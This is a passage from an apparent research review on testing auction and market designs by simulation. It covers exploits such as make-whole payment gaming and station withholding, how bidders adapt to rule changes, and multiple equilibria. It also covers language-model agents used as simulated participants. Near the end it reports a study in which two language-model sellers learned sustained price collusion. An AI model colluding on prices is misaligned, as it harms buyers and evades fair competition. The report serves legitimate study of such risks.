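A simulation that left out make-whole payments would show this strategy losing $34,605. Adding more strategies for the simulated participants to choose from wouldn't help, because the search would test this one and reject it as unprofitable. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices but received $34.6 million in make-whole payments.

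Other strategies depended on links between one day's auction and the next. In spring 2011, JP Morgan bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day and won large orders. For the first two hours of the next day it bid $999, when the market price was about $12. The auction software evaluated one day at a time, and a plant can't shut down instantly, so the operator had to buy power at $999 while the plant wound down. A simulator that treats each day as a separate auction can't produce this result.

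A simulation can exaggerate how profitable an exploit will be if it leaves out the operators, safeguards and fines that protect the real mechanism. In Michigan, JP Morgan changed a plant's stated minimum running time from four hours to 20, which would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if a human operator hadn't stepped in. Another scheme lost $139,000 in a day because the Midwest operator's system blocked the make-whole payments it relied on. JP Morgan also agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and return $125 million.

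FERC's order does not describe how anyone tested the rules before they took effect. The case shows what a narrow simulation would miss, but it isn't evidence that the grid operators relied on one.

### Owners of several stations in the US incentive auction

In the incentive auction, the US communications regulator bought frequencies from television station owners to resell to mobile carriers. It offered the owners prices that fell from round to round, and they could drop out and stay on the air. After the regulator announced its plans, private equity firms bought stations, often several in the same city. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) examines what owners of several stations could gain by holding some of them back.

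To see how withholding works, suppose four stations are worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $60 million to their owners, and the regulator needs two of them off the air. It offers all four the same price and keeps lowering it until only two are still willing to sell. If every station bids honestly, the $30 million station drops out when the price reaches $30 million, and the two cheapest stations sell for that price each.

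Now suppose one firm owns the two cheapest stations. Selling both brings in $60 million for stations worth $30 million, a gain of $30 million. If the firm withholds the $20 million station from the auction, the price stops falling at $60 million, when the most valuable station drops out. The firm then sells its $10 million station for $60 million, gains $50 million, and still owns the station it withheld. The regulator pays $120 million instead of $60 million, and half of that goes to the independent owner of the $30 million station, even though that owner did nothing unusual.

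This example changes whose profit counts, not which bids are allowed, since stations could always drop out. Regret is zero when each station is a separate player, because the $20 million station would give up a $10 million gain by staying out, but it is $20 million when the firm is the player. The theory behind the auction, by Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, assumes that each bidder has only one station. Under that assumption, the auction is strategy-proof, and no group of bidders can deviate together in a way that leaves every member better off. The second guarantee doesn't rule out withholding by a common owner, because the withheld station loses and the owner will accept that loss to raise the firm's total profit.

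To measure the effect, Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the value of each eligible station and simulated the auction twice. First, every station bid its own value, whoever owned it. Then owners of several stations could withhold some of them, and the researchers computed all the equilibria of a simplified auction. Withholding raised total simulated payouts by 13.5% when the regulator was clearing 84 megahertz of spectrum, the amount it eventually bought, and by 42.4% when it was clearing 126 megahertz, its initial target. If withholding raised the real payouts by 13.5%, it accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of the $10.1 billion that stations received.

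That conversion is rough because the simulation substantially underpredicted actual payouts. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two simplifying assumptions, that every eligible station took part and that owners could coordinate their stations only within a limited area. Both assumptions make withholding less effective, so the true effect was probably larger.

The private equity firms' behaviour fits this account. In the auction, they sold 40% of the stations they had bought, at a profit, and they sold another 54% soon afterwards at a loss. An owner who withholds stations would accept such losses, but a speculator who had simply bought too many might end up with similar results. These firms held only a small share of the jointly owned stations, so their purchases can't explain most of the estimated increase. An accurate list of players would also have had to include the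 older station groups.

The regulator knew about the issue before the auction. Newspapers were covering the purchases by 2011, and a congressman asked the regulator about speculation in 2014, two years before the bidding began. Simulation could also address the issue once the model included ownership. Doraszelski and colleagues used it to estimate the cost of withholding and test a remedy. In their simulations, preventing owners from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to earn much in the auction removed between 71% and 89% of the increase.

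### The hindsight objection

The part missing from a simulation is easy to identify after a sale has gone wrong. These four cases are in the literature because something happened, while many other auctions run without a scandal, so the cases don't show how often a simulated mechanism fails for this reason. By contrast, McAfee's review of the first nationwide US spectrum sale found that similar licences sold for similar prices, and it found no evidence that attempts to game the rules helped anyone.

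A fairer test is whether someone could have identified the missing part beforehand from what was known then. In Australia someone plainly could have, because the department normally required a deposit. The same is probably true of New Zealand, since Milgrom notes that Vickrey's original auction already had a reserve price for when only one bid qualifies. Economists had been studying bidders who manipulate prices in multi-item auctions since 1979, so the theory needed to ask about station groups was available long before the incentive auction.

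JP Morgan's bidding is the hardest case. A careful tester would have included make-whole payments, because the formula for them was part of the market's rules, but foreseeing all 12 strategies would have been harder. The company began ten of them while investigators were already examining its bids, and according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), it kept testing the rules after the grid operator had tightened them. FERC had accepted in 2006 that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", and it relies on a general ban on manipulation as well as specific rules.

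The parts of a game seem easier to foresee than the strategies that use them. Before running anything, a tester can ask who owns the bidders, what happens if a winner refuses to pay, which payments depend on the bids, and where else the same firms trade. The tester can then build each answer into the simulator or state it as a limit on what the results cover. Automated search can look for strategies that exploit the parts included, but it cannot add a part that nobody thought to model.

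## How participants adapt when the rules change

A simulator can include every relevant payment, market and owner and still give a wrong forecast if its model of how participants behave is wrong. Testers usually build that model from data on a mechanism already in use. If the new mechanism has different rules, people may stop behaving as they did in the data. Robert Lucas set out this objection in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

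### Lucas's argument

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Analysts fitted equations to past data, for instance on how much of their income households spend, and then held those equations fixed while they varied the policy. Lucas assumed that people choose what serves them best in the circumstances they expect, and that policy is one of those circumstances. A change of policy therefore changes what people choose, so the fitted equations will shift too, and an analyst who holds them fixed will misjudge the policy's effects. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) make a similar point in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*: the rules people follow are responses to the policy environment, and analysts can't treat them as fixed parameters. Lucas accepted that such a model might forecast well while policy stayed the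 same, but he did not count that as evidence that it could compare policies.

A bidding rule fitted to data from format A depends on that format. Let β_A(v) be the bid that a participant with value v makes under format A. To forecast how format B will perform, the tester needs β_B(v), the same participant's bid under B, but has data only on β_A(v).

Programs trained on second-price auctions and moved unchanged into first-price ones behave like the script that bids full value under both formats. In the two-bidder benchmark, revenue with that script doubled from 0.333 to 0.667 when the format changed. The first-price format's false advantage shrinks only gradually as bidders adapt. When one of the two bidders has fully adapted by bidding half of value, the other still wins three auctions in four and pays full value each time, so revenue is 0.542 and more than 60% of the extra revenue remains.

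This example also shows a limit of the critique, whose first premise is that people work out what serves them best. If they are slow to do so, the old bidding rule may forecast the first weeks quite well.

### Estimating values and recomputing behaviour

The standard reply to Lucas is structural estimation. The tester uses people's behaviour under the old rules to infer things that should not depend on the rules, such as values and costs, and then computes how people with those values and costs would behave under the new rules.

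Suppose the data come from first-price auctions. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins and g(b) the rate at which that probability rises with b. A bidder who maximises G(b)(v − b) will choose the bid at which

v = b + G(b)/g(b)

The tester can estimate G and g from the bids, then use this formula to infer the value behind each bid. In the benchmark's equilibrium, rival bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so G(b) is 2b, g(b) is 2, and the inferred value is 2b. A bidder who bids 0.4 must have a value of 0.8, so the tester can predict that they would bid 0.8 in a second-price auction.

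This works only if the bids in the data were best responses. If both bidders bid 80% of their value, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The formula still gives 2b, which is 1.6 times the true value, so the tester forecasts second-price revenue of 0.533 instead of 0.333. More data from the same format wouldn't reveal the mistake, because bidders with values between 0 and 1.6 who bid optimally would produce the same bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, warn that standard estimates of advertisers' values may be too high for this reason.

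The inferred values may also depend on the old rules. Take an advertiser who wants to show an advert once and can try again in the next auction if it loses. If showing the advert is worth $5 and waiting would bring an expected profit of $2, winning now is worth only $3. If a new format raises prices and cuts the profit from waiting to $1, winning now is worth $4. The tester infers the $3 from the old bids, so the estimate is out of date under the new format even though showing the advert is still worth $5. Sellers can also change things that the tester has held fixed, such as their products. According to Network Law Review's *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics*, in industries where firms can do this quickly, forecasts that ignore it can go badly wrong even in the very short run.

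Beliefs are even harder to carry over from one set of rules to another. Bidders in a second-price auction can ignore how their rivals bid, so their bids don't reveal what they believe about their rivals' bidding. A tester needs those beliefs to forecast bids in a first-price auction, and usually assumes that they are correct.

Finally, the tester has to decide when participants will switch to the recomputed behaviour. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) notes that empirical work typically forecasts the effect of a change by computing the new equilibrium, although a market may take a long time to reach it or may never settle. Researchers can measure how long the adjustment takes.

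### Advertising exchanges switch to first-price auctions

When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the advertising space within milliseconds, and software bids on behalf of advertisers. Exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions, but most of them moved to first-price auctions in the late 2010s. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) studies four groups of websites that sold ads through Xandr's exchange and switched formats on different dates. It compares each group's prices with those of websites that had not switched. The websites had told the bidding firms about the change, and every request for a bid stated the format, so ignorance of the rules would not explain a failure to adapt.

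Goke and colleagues estimated the effect in two ways. The simpler method subtracts the price change at the comparison websites from the change at the websites that switched. The other also gives more weight to comparison websites and weeks that resemble the switching group before the change.

| Date of switch | Price rise next day, simpler method | Price rise after one week, weighted method | Time until the rise faded |
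|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 73% | 43% | Over 9 weeks |
| September 2019 | 34% | 25% | 9–10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 41% | 25% | 4–15 weeks |
| June 2020 | 63% | No clear rise | About 4 weeks, by the simpler method |

The June 2020 group was a single website, so its figures are the least reliable. Some versions of the analysis show prices rising again ten weeks after the September 2019 switch, and Goke and colleagues cannot explain why.

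In the later switches to first-price auctions, prices mostly jumped as if many bidders had changed their bidding little, then drifted back towards their old level. If bidders had gone straight to a new equilibrium, prices would have moved once and stayed there. Programs that kept bidding as before would have raised prices permanently. A designer who looked only at the first month would have credited the first-price format with extra revenue that mostly didn't last.

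Some bidders adapted much faster than others. After the 2017 switch, the price paid by advertisers using Xandr's own bidding software rose by 39%, but within a week the rise was no longer distinguishable from zero. For all other advertisers, the price rose by 84% and stayed high for 60 days. The pattern reversed after the April 2020 switch. Advertisers using Xandr's software made only a small share of purchases in that case and cut them by 80%. Goke and colleagues suspect that these advertisers kept buying only the space they valued most.

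Goke and colleagues inferred from prices that bidders were learning, because they had daily totals rather than individual bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer could check this directly on another platform, which switched in early 2019. They had 19 million bids that four firms had placed for 11 long-running adverts, from a month before the switch to three months after it. On this platform too, average prices on a large website rose and then returned to normal in about five weeks.

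Before the switch, an honest second-price bid equalled what the space was worth to the advertiser. For the period afterwards, Alcobendas and Zeithammer calculated the lowest value that could justify each bid. Suppose a bid of 50 cents wins 20% of the time and a bid of 40 cents would have won 16%. If the space is worth x cents, bidding 50 is better than bidding 40 only when 0.20(x − 50) exceeds 0.16(x − 40), so x must be above 90. If the same advertiser was honestly bidding 60 cents before the switch, its bid of 50 is now too high.

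By this test, the firms overbid on eight of the 11 adverts. They had cut their bids by only about 5% on average, and the cost of showing the adverts rose by about 35%. They were bidding as if the space had become at least 30% more valuable, and the overbidding did not shrink over the three months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found no general upward trend in bids to suggest that values were really rising. When they used each advert's highest weekly average before the switch as its value, the firms still overbid on five adverts throughout and on two more in most weeks.

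So the website's average price had returned to normal even though these bidders had not adapted. Other advertisers may have cut their bids further or spent their money elsewhere. A tester who compared an equilibrium model with the average price after five weeks would have found a good match, but for the wrong reason.

The 11 adverts are not a representative sample, and bidding software has improved since 2019, when most of these firms apparently didn't take the reserve price into account. Still, the bidders were large companies with plenty of data. Adapting is hard partly because a bidder's own records are misleading. Its low bids tend to coincide with weak competition, so they win more often than a low bid would at other times. The software has to experiment to find out how far it can safely cut a bid.

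A live trial that ends too soon has the same weakness as a simulation with fixed bidders. Google tested first-price auctions for a few months on 10% of the advertising space in one of its products before switching. Alcobendas and Zeithammer argue that such short trials are likely to greatly overestimate the long-run profit from first-price rules, because the bidders haven't finished adapting.

### Six years of bidding in a new electricity market

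Britain's electricity grid operator has to keep the grid's frequency within 1% of 50 hertz. To correct sudden imbalances, it pays power stations to stand ready to change their output within seconds, a service known as frequency response. Until November 2005, stations had to provide it at a fixed price. After that, owners named a price for each generating unit every month, and the operator paid that price for whatever it used.

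Doraszelski and colleagues followed this market for six years. Demand and the set of sellers were fairly stable for the first three and a half years, so they attribute most of the changes in bids during that time to learning.

| Period | Average price per megawatt-hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 – February 2007 | Rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1–£3 |
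| March 2007 – May 2009 | Fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| June 2009 – October 2011 | Between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | About £0.5 |

In the first period, firms had no history to learn from. Some tried different bids for different units, some followed their rivals, and others left their bids alone for months. A manager at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Drax's rising bids pushed the average price to its peak. In the second period, two competitors, Barking and Seabank, cut their bids sharply and took business from Drax, which then lowered its own bids. By the third period, bids were close to their equilibrium levels and stayed close even as the market changed.

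Doraszelski and colleagues tested which behaviour model best predicted the bids in the second and third periods. They didn't try to fit the first period, because firms behaved too differently from one another and experimented too much. In the learning models, each firm expects its rivals to bid much as they have in the past and estimates from the accumulating data how strongly the grid operator reacts to price. In the second period, learning models that gave more weight to recent months predicted bids noticeably better than the equilibrium did. In the third, the equilibrium did about as well as the best learning models. A forecaster who had known in 2005 that the price would later be about £4.8 would still have been a third too low for February 2007.

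Firms may have been slow to adapt because their mistakes cost them little. The energy company RWE rarely changed its bids, and Doraszelski and colleagues estimate that it lost £768,000 over six years compared with the best bids in hindsight, or about 3% of its profit. Among the ten largest firms, this loss, or regret, ranged from 0.5% to 8% of profit, although most bids were around 15% to 20% away from the best ones. So a tester who stops searching once regret is small can still end up with prices far from equilibrium.

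The number of rounds is a poor guide to how long adaptation takes. The power companies took three and a half to four years to adapt, but they bid only once a month, so they adapted in fewer than 50 rounds. The advertising exchange in Goke and colleagues' study ran hundreds of millions of auctions a day, and prices still took weeks or months to settle. A learning algorithm that settles after 10,000 simulated auctions therefore does not show whether real bidders will need a week or a year.

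### School applications and one-time participants

Bidders in these markets could try again, but a family applying for a school place usually gets one attempt per child, so it can't learn much from its own mistakes.

Many cities, including Boston until the mid-2000s, have used rules under which each school first admits pupils who listed it first, and those places are final. Suppose a family values a popular school at 100, the nearby school at 80 and any other at 0. The family has a 50% chance in the popular school's lottery and priority at the nearby school, but pupils who list the nearby school first will fill it. If the family lists the popular school first, its expected value is 50, because losing the lottery means losing the nearby school too. Listing the nearby school first guarantees 80, so the family misreports its preferences.

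Deferred acceptance, which replaced the Boston mechanism, keeps every admission provisional until the end of the process. If the popular school rejects the child, the family can still use its priority at the nearby school. Listing the popular school first is now worth 90 on average, so the family does better by ranking the schools honestly. If other families also start listing the popular school first, the child's chance of getting in falls, but the family still loses nothing by listing it first.

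A tester who reruns the old lists under the new rules will place this child in the nearby school both times and conclude that the reform makes no difference to the family. The simulation will also underestimate demand for the popular school. Structural estimation can help, but the tester has to decide which families were misreporting their preferences. A family might submit the same list, with the nearby school first, whether it preferred that school or only wanted to avoid a worse placement.

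The family may also follow advice from parents who applied under the old rules. It would then list the nearby school first and give up 10 points of expected value. Behaviour may settle only as schools and other parents pass on better advice each year. Forecasters should therefore test several assumptions about how many families will keep using the old strategy in the first year, even though the new mechanism is strategy-proof.

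### Whether language-model agents escape the critique

Horton and colleagues argue that language-model agents are less vulnerable to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a change in their environment instead of following a fixed rule. If a tester rewrites the instructions so that winners pay their own bid, a language model can indeed respond without new data, which a fitted bidding rule cannot do. But the critique is about whether the forecast behaviour matches what people will do under the new rules, and an agent can adapt to those rules differently from people.

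Their paper includes one simulated change of rules. Language models acting as employers chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. One had no experience and asked for $13 an hour, and the other had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17. In half the trials, a minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to that level. Across 43 models, the minimum wage led the simulated employers to hire workers with more experience, as it had in an earlier field experiment with real employers. When the instructions gave $12 as the typical wage, the average wage of the person hired rose by $1.98 and their average experience by 0.27 years.

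This is weak evidence that the models reasoned about the new rule, because nobody told them about it and they saw only two higher wage requests. A one-line script that always hires the cheaper applicant, and picks the experienced one in a tie, gives much the same result. It hires the experienced worker at two of the six possible requests without the minimum wage and at four with the minimum wage. The hired worker's average experience rises by 0.33 years and average wage by $2.17. The models also had to hire someone, so the test could not check the field experiment's finding that the minimum wage did little to reduce hiring.

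The effect also depended on information unrelated to the rule. When the instructions left out the typical wage, the wage effect fell to $1.31 and the experience effect to 0.08 years. Horton and colleagues suggest that the models inferred a typical wage from the requests, which the minimum wage had changed. They add that people might do the same. A new rule can therefore change what the agents assume about whatever the instructions leave out, so a tester may not be able to treat beliefs as fixed here either.

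Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) make a related claim on thinner grounds. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, they simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic and wrote that the ability to explore alternative policies positions such models to address the Lucas critique. But analysts in the 1970s could also run their equations under alternative policies, and Lucas doubted that the equations would still hold under them.

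In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a small language model play 100 workers who chose their hours under changing tax rates. The workers took about 120 steps to readjust after each change. When the simulated tax authority changed rates every 8 or 16 steps, it reached only 62–65% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps. This illustrates well why a test should not end before participants have adapted. But the 120 steps depend on the model and its instructions, and there is no basis for converting them into weeks or years in a real labour market. Karten and colleagues also argue that letting the workers vote on who sets the taxes mitigates the Lucas critique, because the rules then evolve with the economy. But voting changes how the rules are chosen, and we still don't know whether real workers would respond to those rules as the simulated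 workers do.

A more capable model may be worse at predicting how participants behave in the first weeks after a rule change. In Shah and colleagues' auctions, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly at equilibrium. A tester who used such a model to forecast the advertising switches would probably have missed the initial jump in prices, because the model would have cut its bids immediately.

Language models can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Horton and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained only on New York taxi routes. It predicted new routes accurately but did far worse when the researchers added detours, because it had learned common sequences of turns without learning a correct street map. Horton and colleagues doubt that broadly trained models have this problem to the same degree, and they recommend giving agents explicit instructions so that the results depend less on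 what the model learned in training. They also expect simulations to be most reliable in settings that are well covered in digital text, but new mechanisms often aren't well covered.

Whether language-model agents change their behaviour as people do therefore has to be tested for each change of rules. A researcher could use the advertising switches for this, giving the agents only the bidding history from before a switch and the announcement of the new format, then comparing the agents' bids with the real ones after one week, five weeks and three months. The researcher would also have to check that the model wasn't simply reproducing published accounts of what happened. An agent that matched only the final prices could still be useful for forecasting settled behaviour, but a seller couldn't use it to predict the first month.

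## Several equilibria, and play that never settles

A tester who correctly models how participants adapt may still be unable to predict the outcome. Some mechanisms have several equilibria with very different revenues, and participants who keep adjusting to one another may never reach any of them.

### Two units and two bidders

Suppose a seller has two identical units, and two bidders each value each unit at 10. Each bidder submits one bid per unit. The two highest of the four bids win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit.

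If each bidder bids 10 for one unit and 0 for the other, each wins one unit for nothing and earns 10. A bidder who raises her second bid to 4 still loses the second unit, but 4 becomes the highest losing bid, so she pays 4 for the unit she was getting free. To win both units she has to outbid her rival's 10, but then she pays 10 for each and makes no profit. Neither bidder can gain by changing her bids, so this is an equilibrium with revenue of 0.

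If each bidder bids 10 for both units, the price is 10 and nobody earns anything. A bidder who drops her second bid doesn't lower the price, because three bids of 10 are still competing for two units. This is an equilibrium too, and revenue is 20. In fact, both bidders can make any second bid between 0 and 10, as long as it is the same one:

| Each bidder's two bids | Price per unit | Profit per bidder | Revenue |
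|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 and 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A solver that looks for profitable switches stops at the first equilibrium it reaches. It stops at once whether it starts from honest bids, which give revenue of 20, or with each bidder asking for one unit, which gives 0. Suppose another format reliably raises 11. A designer comparing revenue who sees only one of the solver's results would choose this auction if the solver started from honest bids, and the other format if it started from one-unit bids. A certificate doesn't help, because regret is zero in every row of the table.

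There are two reasons to expect the low price. Both bidders earn more at it, and if bidders choose only between asking for one unit and bidding honestly for two, asking for one never earns less. Both strategies earn nothing against an honest rival, but against a rival who asks for one unit, asking for one earns 10 and bidding honestly earns 0. Bidders who copy whoever earns more would therefore drift towards a price of zero.

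The low price also doesn't depend on bidders knowing each other's values. *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn, 1998) gives an example in which each bidder's values for a first and a second unit are the higher and lower of two random draws. Bidding honestly for the first unit and zero for the second is an equilibrium, and the only one in which bids vary continuously with values. To see why, suppose values range from 0 to 10 and a bidder considers bidding 5 for a second unit worth 6 to her. Her rival's bid for a first unit is below 5 only a quarter of the time. Otherwise her bid of 5 loses and raises the price of her first unit from 0 to 5. Even when she wins the second unit, she pays her rival's bid for both units, which on average costs slightly more than the second unit is worth to her. Bidding 5 instead of zero therefore leaves her about 3.9 worse off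 on average.

Adding uncertainty about values therefore eliminates the high-price equilibrium in this example. It doesn't always rule out multiple equilibria, since Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn find a continuum of them in some other two-unit auctions.

### Three rounds of bidding in Germany

*Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter, 2001) describes the German spectrum auction of 1999, in which Mannesmann's opening bids could be read as an offer to split the ten blocks equally. In the second round, Mannesmann's main rival, T-Mobil, bid 40.01 million marks on each of blocks 1–5, or about 20 million per megahertz. Nobody bid in the third round, which ended an auction that people had expected to last for days. The two companies won five blocks each, for a total of 416 million marks.

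Grimm and colleagues argue that the companies didn't need to collude to reach this outcome. In their model, two bidders have the same values, know this, and value each additional block less than the last. Each bids on five blocks and defends them. If Mannesmann took a sixth, T-Mobil would outbid it on the cheapest of its six blocks, and Mannesmann would be back to five at a higher total price. The auction's activity rule also helped, because a bidder that had reduced its demand could not increase it later. T-Mobil therefore committed itself to an equal split by bidding on only five blocks. In a slightly simpler version of the model, the equal split at low prices is the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats.

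This explanation fits the auction well, but Grimm and colleagues built the model after seeing the result, and they had advised one of the bidders. The model also begins after two smaller phone companies have dropped out. In the real auction, Mannesmann had to open high enough to drive them away, so the price was well above the minimum bid of 1 million marks.

The case complicates d'Eon and colleagues' warning that simulated bidders who know one another's exact values tend to coordinate in ways real bidders could not. According to Grimm and colleagues, the two German companies had a good idea of each other's values, and they coordinated in three rounds. Before dismissing a simulated auction that ends almost immediately, a tester should ask how much the real bidders know about one another's values.

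### Criteria for choosing among equilibria

Theorists have long looked for general criteria that would rule out implausible equilibria. Milgrom and Mollner (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, propose one called test-set equilibrium. They assume that the most likely departure from an equilibrium is a single participant switching to another strategy that is just as profitable. The "test set" consists of the equilibrium itself and every case in which exactly one participant makes such a switch. An equilibrium fails if some participant has an alternative strategy that never does worse than their equilibrium strategy and sometimes does better, either within the test set or across the whole game.

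The criterion works well in some auctions. When search engines sell several advertising positions at once, for example, it rules out equilibria in which losing advertisers bid implausibly little. But Milgrom and Mollner show that it adds something new mainly with three or more participants. It doesn't help in the two-unit example. At the high price, a bidder earns nothing whatever she does, so every strategy is a best response and the test set includes every possible rival bid. Against some of those bids, bidding 10 for both units earns more than asking for one unit. If the rival bids 3 and 2, it earns 14 rather than 8. The high-price equilibrium therefore passes, and so does the low-price one.

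Even when the test-set criterion removes most equilibria, those that remain can differ widely in revenue. Milgrom and Mollner consider a second-price auction for an object worth either 0 or 1 to both bidders, with equal probability. One bidder knows the value and bids exactly that. The other doesn't know it, and any bid from 0 to 1 is consistent with equilibrium. The criterion leaves only 0 and 1. The seller receives nothing if the uninformed bidder bids 0, and 0.5 on average if she bids 1, since the price is then 1 whenever the object is valuable. A first-price auction raises more than the second-price auction in one of these equilibria and less in the other, so the criterion doesn't determine which format raises more revenue.

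The choice between the two depends on which unlikely event the uninformed bidder worries about, and the tester would need evidence about the particular market to decide that. If a third bidder might turn up and bid at random, the uninformed bidder should bid 0, because a higher bid could make her overpay for a worthless object. If the informed bidder might run short of money, the uninformed bidder should bid 1, because she could then win a valuable object for less than it is worth.

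Sometimes no equilibrium in fixed bids passes the test. Milgrom and Mollner's formula rules out every such equilibrium when three advertisers compete for three positions that attract 4, 2 and 1 clicks, whatever the advertisers' values. Milgrom and Mollner suggest that it is less clear whether bidding will converge in such cases.

### Bids that rise and collapse

Early search advertising is a real example of bidding that did not converge. Overture, later part of Yahoo, sold positions beside search results in a first-price auction that never closed. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and some used software to do it. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids from the year ending in June 2003 in 1,000 of Overture's top markets.

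Edelman and Ostrovsky illustrate the problem with two advertisers, one that values a click at $0.60 and one that values it at $0.80. When the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top position with $0.61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum of $0.05, which still buys second place. The second now needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so it drops too. The two then outbid each other a cent at a time until they are back at about $0.60, and the cycle starts again. The bids form a sawtooth pattern on a chart, which they found for most keywords most of the time.

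A simulation that stops after a fixed number of rounds could give a top price anywhere between $0.06 and $0.61. For a single advertising slot, Edelman and Ostrovsky put the average price halfway between the minimum and the lower advertiser's value. That is about $0.33 with these numbers, compared with $0.60 in a second-price auction.

The effect on Overture's actual revenue is less clear. Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value and calculated what Overture would have earned by charging each advertiser for the clicks it took from others, a rule that makes honest bidding a best response. Revenue would have been 7% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders, but 34% lower on average across all keywords. Both revenue estimates are probably too low, because an advertiser's highest bid may be less than its true value, but they don't support a general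 claim that cycles reduce the seller's revenue.

Changing the payment rule may not have stopped the cycling either. In spring 2005, when Google and Yahoo were using variants of the second-price auction, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes. On both sites, the median time before a new advertiser took the top position was 14 minutes. This evidence is indirect, since an advertiser could also lose its position by running out of budget, but it is hard to reconcile with advertisers who bid their values and leave their bids unchanged.

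### Irregular learning in larger games

An analyst can average over cycles because they repeat, but in larger games learning can be so irregular that no pattern repeats. Galla and Farmer found cycles and chaos in two-player games with random payoffs in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). Sanders, Galla and Farmer extended the work to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016).

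Sanders and colleagues simulated games with two to five players, from 500 random starting points for each setting, and calculated mathematically what happens as the number of actions becomes very large. Each player scores every action by what it would have earned in the past, giving recent results more weight, and chooses high-scoring actions more often.

Players who forgot the past quickly usually settled on the same strategies wherever they started. Players with long memories whose payoffs tended to rise and fall together settled on one of several outcomes, depending on where they started. If one player's gain tended to be another's loss, players with long memories often never settled. In these competitive games, the range of conditions under which learning fails to settle grows roughly with the square root of the number of players.

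Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. A tester who stops every run at the same point may therefore count some slow runs as permanently unstable.

Sanders and colleagues studied random games and only one family of learning rules, so their results don't show how often bidding in an auction will be chaotic. In an auction, unlike in a random game, similar bids usually have similar payoffs, and under second-price rules each bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. But the results undermine the common assumption that participants who learn sensibly will reach equilibrium given enough time.

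### Learning programs that settle on low prices

Programs that settle haven't necessarily reached an equilibrium either. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs, which ended up bidding 0.24 on average in first-price auctions for an object worth 1, chose among 19 bids spaced 0.05 apart. Suppose two competing programs have both settled on 0.25. Each wins half the time and earns 0.375 on average. Either could switch to 0.30, win every time and earn 0.70, so each program's regret is 0.325, almost as much as it earns.

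Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for why the programs bid so low in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. They found most support for one based on what happens after a program experiments with a new bid. Say both programs bid 0.30 until one tries 0.35 and starts winning every auction. The other keeps losing and tries other bids until it reaches 0.35 too. Each now wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Both programs still have a favourable estimate of 0.30 from when they last shared it, so they eventually return to it. In a second-price auction, a program that outbids its rival doesn't pay its own bid, so it gains nothing by lowering it.

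Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether the programs got stuck only because they gradually stopped experimenting, by running 100 million auctions in which the programs never stopped. Under first-price rules, the programs no longer settled on one bid but moved among several low ones, so prices stayed low.

Later work found that the result depends heavily on the algorithm. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten features of a Q-learning experiment at once, including the number of bidders, the learning rate and the way programs explore. With constant values, the auction format made almost no difference to average revenue, although an average over so many settings can hide large effects in some of them. Second-price auctions raised more revenue when the bidders were contextual bandits, which use information about each auction, but first-price auctions raised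 more with budget-pacing programs, which lower their bids when they are spending too fast. Rawat notes that pacing programs are closer to what large advertising platforms use. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also links the low first-price revenue to specific versions of Q-learning in which the bidders use matching programs.

Mixing different programs can prevent coordination. In a pricing game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds. When a Q-learning program replaced one of them, sustained collusion did not emerge. A simulation that uses copies of one program may therefore overstate how easily real competitors would coordinate.

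A tester also cannot rule out collusion by choosing programs that are known to learn well. By a common standard, a program learns well if, over a long run, it does almost as well as it would have by repeating the best single action. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that sellers who meet this standard can still end up colluding on price, and it cites similar results for auctions.

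### Reporting a range instead of one outcome

A sound study should run its simulations from many starting points. If 5% of starting points lead to a particular outcome, the chance of missing it is 60% with ten runs and less than 1% with 100. The study should also use several algorithms, because one may never reach an equilibrium that another finds easily. d'Eon and colleagues used two very different algorithms for their clock auctions and checked how much a bidder could still gain by switching strategies. They also made the simulated bidders choose a random action 1% of the time during training, to discourage equilibria that collapse after one mistake.

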